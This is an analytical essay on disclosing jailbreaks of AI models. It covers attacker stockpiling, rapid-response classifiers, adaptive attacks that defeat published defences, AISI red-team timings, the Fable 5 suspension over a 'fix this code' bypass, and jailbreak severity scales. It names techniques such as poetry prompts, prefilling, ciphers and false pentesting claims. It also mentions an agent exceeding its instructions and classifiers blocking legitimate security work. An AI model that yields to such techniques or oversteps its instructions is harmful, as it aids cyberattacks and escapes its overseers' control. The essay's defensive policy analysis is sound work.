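For some hosted models, attackers already have more jailbreaks than they need. In their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, already public techniques. One more prompt that works on those two models would barely change an attacker's chance of having a working jailbreak. A prompt that works on a model that had resisted all the combinations might matter much more.

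Many of the jailbreaks may be variations on the same few tricks, so hundreds of jailbreaks don't imply hundreds of separate weaknesses. If the toolkit fails to break a model, that doesn't prove the model is secure. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

FAR.AI's result also shows that a technique can be more useful combined with others than alone. Twenty techniques can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A twenty-first adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Most of these combinations would probably fail, but researchers who test a new technique only on its own could underestimate what it adds to existing ones.

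Some techniques need no special tools. The Indian Express reported that researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by writing requests as poetry. Anyone who reads that sentence can try the idea, so withholding the researchers' code would do little to stop people from using it. Their best poems might still save an attacker some time.

### Where attackers' techniques came from

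Public accounts of real misuse rarely explain where the attackers learned their techniques. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic, they pretended to be doing legitimate security testing and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Researchers had already published both ideas, but the hackers could easily have thought of them independently. The security company LayerX later found that Claude would attack a network if the user simply claimed to be testing its defences ("pentesting"). The hackers probably improvised their techniques, though nobody outside the group can be sure.

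For other criminal use, we usually don't know where the jailbreaks came from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks, but don't describe the techniques. The influence of research is clearest in refusal removal. Others turned Arditi and colleagues' method into convenient tools, and 10a Labs classed about a quarter of the applications it found for altered models as explicitly malicious. So people did adopt a published method, but we can't tell how many of the applications caused harm, or how many developers would otherwise have used fine-tuning.

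Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains members to jailbreak models for help repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. It is unknown whether the techniques came from research, social media or the members' own experiments. A reliable published prompt would presumably be useful to such a group, because it could teach the prompt to people who couldn't devise one. These reports are evidence of intent, but they don't establish that the models' advice worked.

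These cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it monitors how people use Claude, but it can't monitor someone running an altered model on a private computer. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent hosted models and careless attackers. A lack of cases linked to published papers is also only weak evidence that publication is safe, because investigators often can't find out what an attacker had read.

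10a Labs found that people published nearly four times as many altered models each month after a one-command tool became available. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and it is good evidence that a tool can spread a technique quickly, but it doesn't show that attacks increased.

### Jailbreaks that attackers save

We may also see few strong jailbreaks because attackers are saving them. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and block it. An attacker who expects much more capable models soon might therefore wait. If so, developers will overestimate their safeguards if they judge them by the attacks they see now.

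The essay supports this with a simple model. A jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so its chance of still working halves every *h* months. The value of using it grows by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait,

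Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ,

or no time at all if this is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, which is how long it takes for the length of task that AI can complete to double on METR's measure. If a jailbreak's half-life is three months, the attacker should use it more or less immediately. With a half-life of six months, waiting about four months raises its expected value by 22%. With a half-life of a year, waiting 13 months raises it by 90%.

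The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how long jailbreaks last, which nobody has measured well. The essay mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws last a median of about five years. Jailbreaks of hosted models may last much less time, since developers can retrain their classifiers within weeks. But an approach that exploits how developers generally train models could last much longer than any particular prompt.

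The model also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once. Suppose they could use it today and again later, and that today's use has a probability *d* of exposing it. Using it both times is worth 1 + (1 − *d*)*U* and waiting is worth *U*, so waiting is better only if *d* is greater than 1/*U*. That threshold is 53% for a jailbreak with a one-year half-life and 82% for one with a six-month half-life. A spy planning a large campaign might expect such a high risk, but a fraudster who needs a few messages written probably wouldn't, and might also prefer money now to more money next year.

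The Indian Express reports that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so that they can use them before companies close the loopholes. This doesn't show that they are waiting for better models. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no confirmed case.

If some attackers keep private stockpiles of jailbreaks, publishing one they already have gives them nothing new, and the jailbreak may become useless to them once the developer responds. Publication helps attackers who didn't already have the jailbreak, and how much it helps them depends largely on how long the jailbreak keeps working.

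## Whether publication leads to repairs

A published jailbreak does the least harm when the developer soon stops it from working. How long the protection lasts depends on what the developer repairs. Suppose somebody posts the exact message that gets the library assistant to reveal the murderer. The library could block that message, but readers would only have to reword it. It could train a classifier to catch every role-play request for an ending, which would stop the reworded versions but not the same question in Welsh. It could also remove the cause by using a model that was not trained on the novel, so that no wording would work.

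Developers of hosted models regularly block single prompts and sometimes whole classes of attack, but they rarely fix the weakness that makes an attack work. Qi and colleagues explained in 2024 why prefilling works and published a training method that nearly stopped it on one model. Two years later, Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling still broke almost every open-weight model they tested.

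### Blocking a class of attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose that developers focus less on building a perfect defence and more on making quick repairs. They tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of a new attack.

Peng and colleagues used a small classifier to read each prompt before it reached the model. They collected one successful example of each of six kinds of attack, including ciphers, long lists of invented exchanges and gradual pressure over several turns. They then had a language model make 1,000 attempts to imitate each kind, aimed at other harmful requests, and retrained the classifier on the results together with harmless prompts. Because the model writing the imitations might have refused, they prefilled its answers, which is itself a jailbreak technique.

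Averaged over three target models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as Morse code in place of the ciphers in the examples. Adding the imitations lowered the average success rate across both sets from 12% to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also tried simple rules that look for patterns in the text. These worked well against attacks of the same kinds but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones.

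Retraining barely increased the number of harmless prompts the classifier refused. The increase would probably be larger on prompts from other sources, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on prompts from the same public collection.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so none were designed to get around the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design such attacks. The approach also requires the developer to learn of a new attack quickly, and it works best when no single success does serious harm. A repair on the third day may still prevent a misuse that takes weeks of conversation with the model, but it comes too late if the attacker needs only one answer.

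If one example per kind of attack is enough for a good repair, a private report gives the developer most of what it needs. Publishing the prompt would help other developers whose models have the same weakness, but it would also help attackers, who, like developers, could have a language model write a thousand imitations of it.

Developers have since adopted much of this approach. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, blocks it and tests again, and Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks. But Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are compatible if Google means removing the cause of jailbreaks, which nobody has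 done quickly. But the difficulty of removing the cause isn't a good reason to turn away reports that would allow a faster partial repair.

### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences perform much worse against a determined opponent than in their own papers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tailoring each attack to the defence's design. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences, whereas the papers that introduced them had mostly reported rates near zero.

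Two of the defences are meant to keep an application on its user's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which over 500 participants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

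A third defence, RPO, adds an optimised prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests. Two adaptive attacks against it succeeded 98% and 96% of the time. For all three defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it. The defences apparently blocked a fixed set of prompts without correcting the underlying weakness.

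The study has a deliberately narrow scope. The researchers assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power and varying levels of access, up to complete knowledge of the model's internals. They tested each defence alone, though developers normally combine several, and they used different benchmarks for different defences, so we can't use the results to rank them. Their main aim was to find out whether an attacker could beat each defence, not how much computing that would take. They argue that a defence which falls to a day's work on a cluster of processors doesn't provide real security, though a developer might still want every attack to require that much work.

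The attackers adapted, but nobody updated the defences in response. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a fixed defence, but much weaker evidence against a service whose operators keep repairing it. A test in which both sides kept adapting over months would settle the question, but no one has run one yet.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations have the same problem. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a refusal direction. When they optimised the attack to evade this detector, 78% of attempts jailbroke one older open model undetected, and 90% did so on another. They report that their own detector, which tracks how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on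 a 7-billion-parameter model. Given what happened to the 12 earlier defences, it seems wise to withhold judgement until other people have attacked it.

### The UK institute's tests

The best public record of how hosted models have changed comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests their safeguards in cooperation with developers. Its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

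The time needed to jailbreak leading systems has risen sharply in at least one field. AISI tested two of them, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts broke the older system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, so publication had evidently not led the developer to fix it. Breaking the newer system took over 7 hours and required them to develop a new jailbreak.

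Later results on cyberattacks are less encouraging. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours and could not verify OpenAI's final repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes repeated testing of the next generation, whose flagship is GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI tried again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with no apparent loss of ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

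| System tested | Subject | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

The rows don't form a single trend. AISI says that biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. The testers of GPT-5.6 could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker wouldn't have this help and would probably need much longer.

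OpenAI repaired its safeguards against one attack that it found in its own search. It used over 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks, and measured how many cybersecurity tasks an attacker could complete with the best one. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made further changes. The 0% applies only to that attack, and AISI's results are a better guide to what a new one could do.

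### Safer models or costlier attacks

A model is safer against most people when a jailbreak takes more hours of expert work to develop, because most people lack the time or the expertise. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its own testers to develop such an attack, but a day's work would hardly hinder a well-funded group.

The protection also disappears once somebody has found the jailbreak, because the work of finding it doesn't have to be repeated. AISI's two biological jailbreaks performed similarly even though one took about 40 times as much effort. If a hundred people share a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, that is about four minutes of work per person. Publishing a working jailbreak therefore saves readers more work as models become harder to break, and that work was keeping them out.

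Faster repairs force an attacker to search for new jailbreaks more often. If a developer blocks each jailbreak after *L* days and a new one takes *S* hours to find, an attacker who wants continuous access has to search for an average of *S*/*L* hours a day. With *S* = 7, that is half an hour a day if repairs take 14 days, and seven hours if they take one. The older system took 10 minutes to break, so even daily repairs would require only 10 minutes of searching a day. A developer therefore needs both strong safeguards and quick repairs, since each is much less useful without the other. The calculation assumes that the next jailbreak is as hard to find as the last, which may not be true if the repair leaves close variations working. It also counts expert hours, which will matter less if attackers can automate most of the search with methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

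Models don't become harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and money a company puts into them.

This also explains why the results vary between companies. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that his team might need about 30 minutes to break the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. A published jailbreak may therefore lead to a thorough repair at one company and none at another.

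### Why released weights stay broken

A developer can repair a hosted model for all its users because every request passes through the developer's computers, but the repair takes continuing work. GPT-5.6 Sol has classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and OpenAI has to train these separately for each model because activation patterns differ. Several versions of a model may also be in use at once, and a repair protects everyone only if it reaches each of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company released a new version of Sol that month with the same safeguards, while users of its coding tool Codex stayed on the July version.

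Some of the burden of stricter safeguards falls on harmless users. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can interfere with legitimate work. It lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. If a developer responds to every new jailbreak by blocking more, these disruptions will add up, so a fair measure of repair should include the legitimate requests it blocks.

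Developers can't apply any of these repairs to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so they have to remove the cause before release. The most promising way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted retraining well, but the result may not apply to every kind of model. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not withstand fine-tuning.

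Open-weight models also limit how long a repair to a hosted model can keep an ability away from attackers. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker who can't jailbreak today's best hosted model could wait about half a year and download an open-weight model with similar cybersecurity abilities.

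A repair that lasts only until open-weight models catch up is still worth making if people use the delay. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. Companies could spend those months using the same models to find and fix flaws in their software.

### An example of timing

The effect of publishing a jailbreak depends on whether attackers or the developer would act first. Suppose that attackers would take 60 days to discover a jailbreak without publication, that they misuse it in 10 cases a day once they know of it, and that the developer needs 14 days to fix it.

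If the researcher publishes immediately, attackers can use the jailbreak for the 14 days the developer needs to fix it, which leads to 140 cases. If the researcher reports it privately, the fix arrives 46 days before attackers would have found the jailbreak, so there are no cases. If the researcher stays silent, attackers find the jailbreak on day 60, and even if the developer notices that same day, the fix takes another 14 days and there are again 140 cases.

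Now suppose no fix is possible, as with a method for removing refusals from weights people already have. Immediate publication starts misuse 60 days earlier, which adds 600 cases. After that, misuse continues at the same rate whether or not the researcher published.

Let *r* be the number of cases a day, *F* the days needed for a fix and *D* the days until attackers would find the method themselves. Compared with a private report that the developer acts on, immediate publication adds

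*r* × min(*F*, *D*)

cases. An impossible fix makes *F* infinite, so *D* determines the cost. If attackers already have the method, *D* is zero and publication adds nothing.

| Situation | Publish at once | Report privately | Effect of publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix takes 14 days | 140 | 0 | 140 more cases |
| Fix takes 90 days | 900 | 300 | 600 more |
| No fix is possible (first 60 days) | 600 | 0 | 600 more |
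| Attackers already have the method, fix takes 14 days | 140 | 140 | No difference |
| Attackers already have the method, developer ignores the report until the researcher publishes on day 90 | 140 | 1,040 | 900 fewer |

The last row shows how a private report can do harm. The developer starts work only on day 90, so misuse continues for 104 days instead of 14. The researcher may not know at the start which kind of developer they are dealing with.

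Usually some attackers know a method and others don't. Suppose a few groups already cause two cases a day, and publication would raise this to 10. If a fix takes 14 days, there would be 28 cases with a private report and 140 with immediate publication, so publication adds 112. If there is no fix, publication adds eight cases a day until everyone else would have found the method, or 480 in all if that takes 60 days. Researchers who say that attackers already know a method therefore need to say how many do.

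A fix may also be incomplete. If the developer blocks the published prompt but close variations still work, perhaps one case in ten succeeds. A researcher who reports privately and publishes on day 14, when the fix is ready, then adds one case a day until day 60, or 46 cases. That is far fewer than 600, but the number depends on whether the developer has blocked a single prompt or a class of attacks.

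## Telling a dangerous jailbreak from ordinary security work

How urgently a developer should fix a jailbreak depends on how dangerous it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak technique was, and Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks as a result.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic offers only to selected partners. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Tom's Hardware reports that the order even covered Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

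Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government cited national security without specifying its concerns. Officials told Anthropic about one potential jailbreak, but only verbally. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. The officials attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and withdraw the model. The US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model in this way. According to CyberScoop, the alarm came from an Amazon threat intelligence report.

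Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they rephrased a red-teaming exercise as a request to repair code, and that the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code".

Anthropic says this was the kind of routine defensive work that programmers request every day. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic gave the same task to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce both the vulnerabilities and the demonstration. Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal procedure based on technical facts.

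Outsiders have had little information for judging how dangerous the bypass was. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that it was minor at most, but acknowledged knowing very little about the specifics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) confirmed that Anthropic's new classifier works against the technique, but this doesn't settle how dangerous the original weakness was. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the approval, he spoke of the need to "ensure alignment across the US Government" and of American leadership in AI. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

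Another result received less attention. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's own model card, AISI developed a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. If that is right, Anthropic had itself disclosed a weakness arguably more serious than the one behind the suspension.

Resilient Cyber also cites a proof, published that June by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the successful prompts are to find. But if every model has some jailbreak, the existence of one can't by itself justify withdrawing a model, so officials and developers need a way to judge how severe a jailbreak is.

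### Why the wording of a request isn't enough

When a defender and an attacker both ask for a program's flaws, a classifier that reads the request is trying to estimate

odds(attacker | request) = odds(attacker) × P(request | attacker) ÷ P(request | defender).

Suppose one attacker uses the model for every 1,000 defenders. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to type a given request, the odds that it came from an attacker stay at 1 to 1,000, and a classifier can't use the wording to tell them apart. Blocking such requests obstructs 1,000 defenders for every attacker it stops. Defenders can add that they are authorised testers, but attackers can make the same claim, as the hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state did.

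Anthropic sorts requests by how much the work usually helps attackers and defenders. In July, it published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
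| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some harmless requests fall within this margin. For example, when Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier sent the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

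Two of the rows cover finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other models can also find, because defenders gain more from knowing about them, but not flaws that only top experts would notice. A request to review a program doesn't show which kind of flaw the program contains, and an honest user may not know either.

Anthropic also acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a patch, so it blocks automatic exploit writing. Under these categories, the code review in the Amazon case could be low-risk, but the exploit demonstration was high-risk, whatever the researchers intended. This weakens the claim that the whole episode was routine defensive work, but it doesn't show that the demonstration gave attackers anything new.

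### Anthropic's severity scale

Along with the categories, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with its partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

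An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The first criterion, capability gain, is how much more the attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools they already have. It scores the maximum of 4 when misuse would have severe consequences and the model either produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. Output that an expert must first check for false alarms scores lower. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

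Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a standard database attack of the kind found in tutorials is rated CJS-0.

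The table applies the scale to Amazon's technique, using what is publicly known.

| Criterion | What it measures | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | Above 0, since it found more than one vulnerability |
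| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models a working attack needs | High for finding flaws if one short sentence was enough, uncertain for exploits |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | High or 0, depending on how the assessor reads the rule |

On Anthropic's evidence, the technique is CJS-0, and the other three rows don't count. But a prompt that looks like ordinary work tends to be easy to use and to think of, so even a small capability gain could raise the total well above the minimum. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on one comparison, which Anthropic ran itself.

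That comparison showed that other models could find the flaws Amazon's researchers had found, but not whether the same prompt would get Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss in harder code. Anthropic says it wants to keep exactly this ability from attackers, so a bypass that unlocked it would deserve a high score. An independent tester could find out by running the prompt on Fable 5 and its rivals, using programs whose flaws range from obvious to very obscure.

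The rule for discoverability is also ambiguous. A technique gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Amazon reported its technique privately, but any programmer might type the same words, and the draft doesn't specify which score should apply.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyberattacks. It uses nearly the same four criteria, named capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic contributed to the framework.

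The Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope together measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. Adding the results gives a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. In Anthropic's draft, only a capability gain of zero has that effect, so a jailbreak with a small gain can still get a high total if it is broad, easy and public. The Forum's ceiling should keep such a jailbreak's rating down.

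The two scales also define the highest capability gain differently. Anthropic asks whether the output would help an expert, while the Forum gives a 3 when the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as the same model without safeguards. The Forum's definition is close to what Zhu and colleagues measured, and it is easier to test because the developer has an unguarded copy to compare with. A mediocre model might keep all its abilities when jailbroken and still offer attackers nothing new. The definition alone would overrate that jailbreak, so the moving baseline has to correct for it.

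Tom's Hardware illustrates the baseline with denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. Criminals already sell these as a service, so a jailbroken model that can launch an ordinary one adds nothing and scores zero. It would score higher only if its attack were better than the ones for sale. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through its usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

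A jailbreak scores 3 for scope if it works unchanged on at least two unrelated kinds of task, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Amazon's technique would probably score less, because finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are closely related. The Forum gives a discovery score of zero to techniques that need a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure. A three-word prompt needs none of these, so it would score above zero even while Amazon kept it confidential. With no capability gain, however, the overall result would be the same as on Anthropic's scale.

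Kumari reports that the Forum will test the framework against different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum advises people not to rely on the ratings before then.

### What could go wrong with the scores

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave companies a common vocabulary, but many of them also used it to decide what to fix first. It works badly for that because it doesn't account for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether they can reach the machine that has it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

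A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the effort. Jailbreaks have no equivalent yet. Building one would require records of which jailbreaks attackers use, and only the developers of hosted models can collect most of those records.

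The damage a jailbreak can do also depends on where the model is deployed. A customer-service chatbot that has lost its safeguards might embarrass its owner, while an agent with control of a company's servers could shut the company down. Resilient Cyber wants scores to reflect the systems and data a model can reach, but expects most organisations to skip the extra work, as most did with CVSS.

CNAS proposes different criteria that would capture part of this. Assessors would consider a jailbreak's universality, the danger of what it unlocks, how widely it has spread, and its depth, meaning whether it works for a single reply, a conversation or a long agentic task. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and match the response to the risk. Possible responses range from patching the weakness to verifying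 users' identities and, at the extreme, cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their systems, which would not require restricting the model.

Another objection is that the scorers may have a conflict of interest. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum told a congressional subcommittee that it is an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies also build models that the framework would rate. A low rating can save a developer an expensive repair and, after June, possibly an export ban. It is awkward that Anthropic's scale, applied with Anthropic's evidence, gives the lowest possible rating to the incident that took its best public model off the market. The rating may be right, but someone without a stake in it should check it.

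Developers aren't the only people with an interest in the result. Researchers who earn bounties would prefer high ratings, and officials who expect blame for an attack might too. Amazon is a member of the Forum and helped draft Anthropic's scale, yet its researchers reported the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit whose scoring system for AI vulnerabilities has reached version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so this recommendation also comes from someone with an interest.

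A less obvious drawback of the moving baseline is that one developer's poor safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers who failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can do the job equally well with Grok, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 adds nothing, and zero is the correct score for uplift. If all developers released more capable models with poor safeguards, ratings could fall while attackers became more dangerous.

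A score without a baseline has the opposite problem. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, calculates

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*),

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of test subjects to which the technique adapts, and *F* the average quality of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and scores 80% for quality gets 6.95. Here, success on many companies' models raises the score. On the other two scales, the fact that many models can already do the task lowers it. 0DIN's score is useful for learning how widespread a weakness is, but it doesn't measure how much attackers gain from it.

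### Models with weaker safeguards for vetted users

A developer can check who the user is, rather than guess their purpose from the request, and give trusted defenders a model that refuses less. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme takes a similar approach. The government accepted this distinction between users during the suspension. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more capable model, to selected government organisations, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

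Most of the work that vetting would allow is in Anthropic's high-risk dual-use category, including penetration testing, exploit development and security assessments of industrial equipment. A developer can also grant an exemption for one subject and keep its other safeguards, as Anthropic evidently did when Tracebit tested Opus 4.8.

The earlier calculation shows why a credential can help distinguish attackers from defenders when the wording of a request cannot. Suppose that 30% of defenders hold a credential and 0.3% of attackers have stolen or faked one. Attackers are then one hundredth as likely as defenders to have one, so the odds that a user with a credential is an attacker fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. But if the developer refuses everyone else, it turns away 70% of the defenders.

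Admitting more organisations reduces this exclusion but increases the chance of a leak. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one of 50 does so in a given year is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). With 500 organisations, it is over 99%. A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close it once it notices the theft, but an agent may do a lot of damage before then. Vetting an organisation also doesn't establish that it has permission to attack a particular target. An employee could misuse the access, and an agent that refuses less could go beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's did in July.

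Large companies and government agencies will find it easiest to qualify. The student defenders in *Defensive Refusal Bias* probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would many small companies, volunteers who maintain free software, or independent researchers. Rules based on nationality would exclude even more people. The June order locked both foreign defenders and foreign attackers out of Fable 5, but the attackers could still use Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence.

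## Private reporting and staged release

A severity rating is useful only if the person who finds a jailbreak has someone to report it to. Under staged disclosure, a researcher reports the jailbreak privately to the developer, allows a set time to fix it, and then publishes what others can learn from it.

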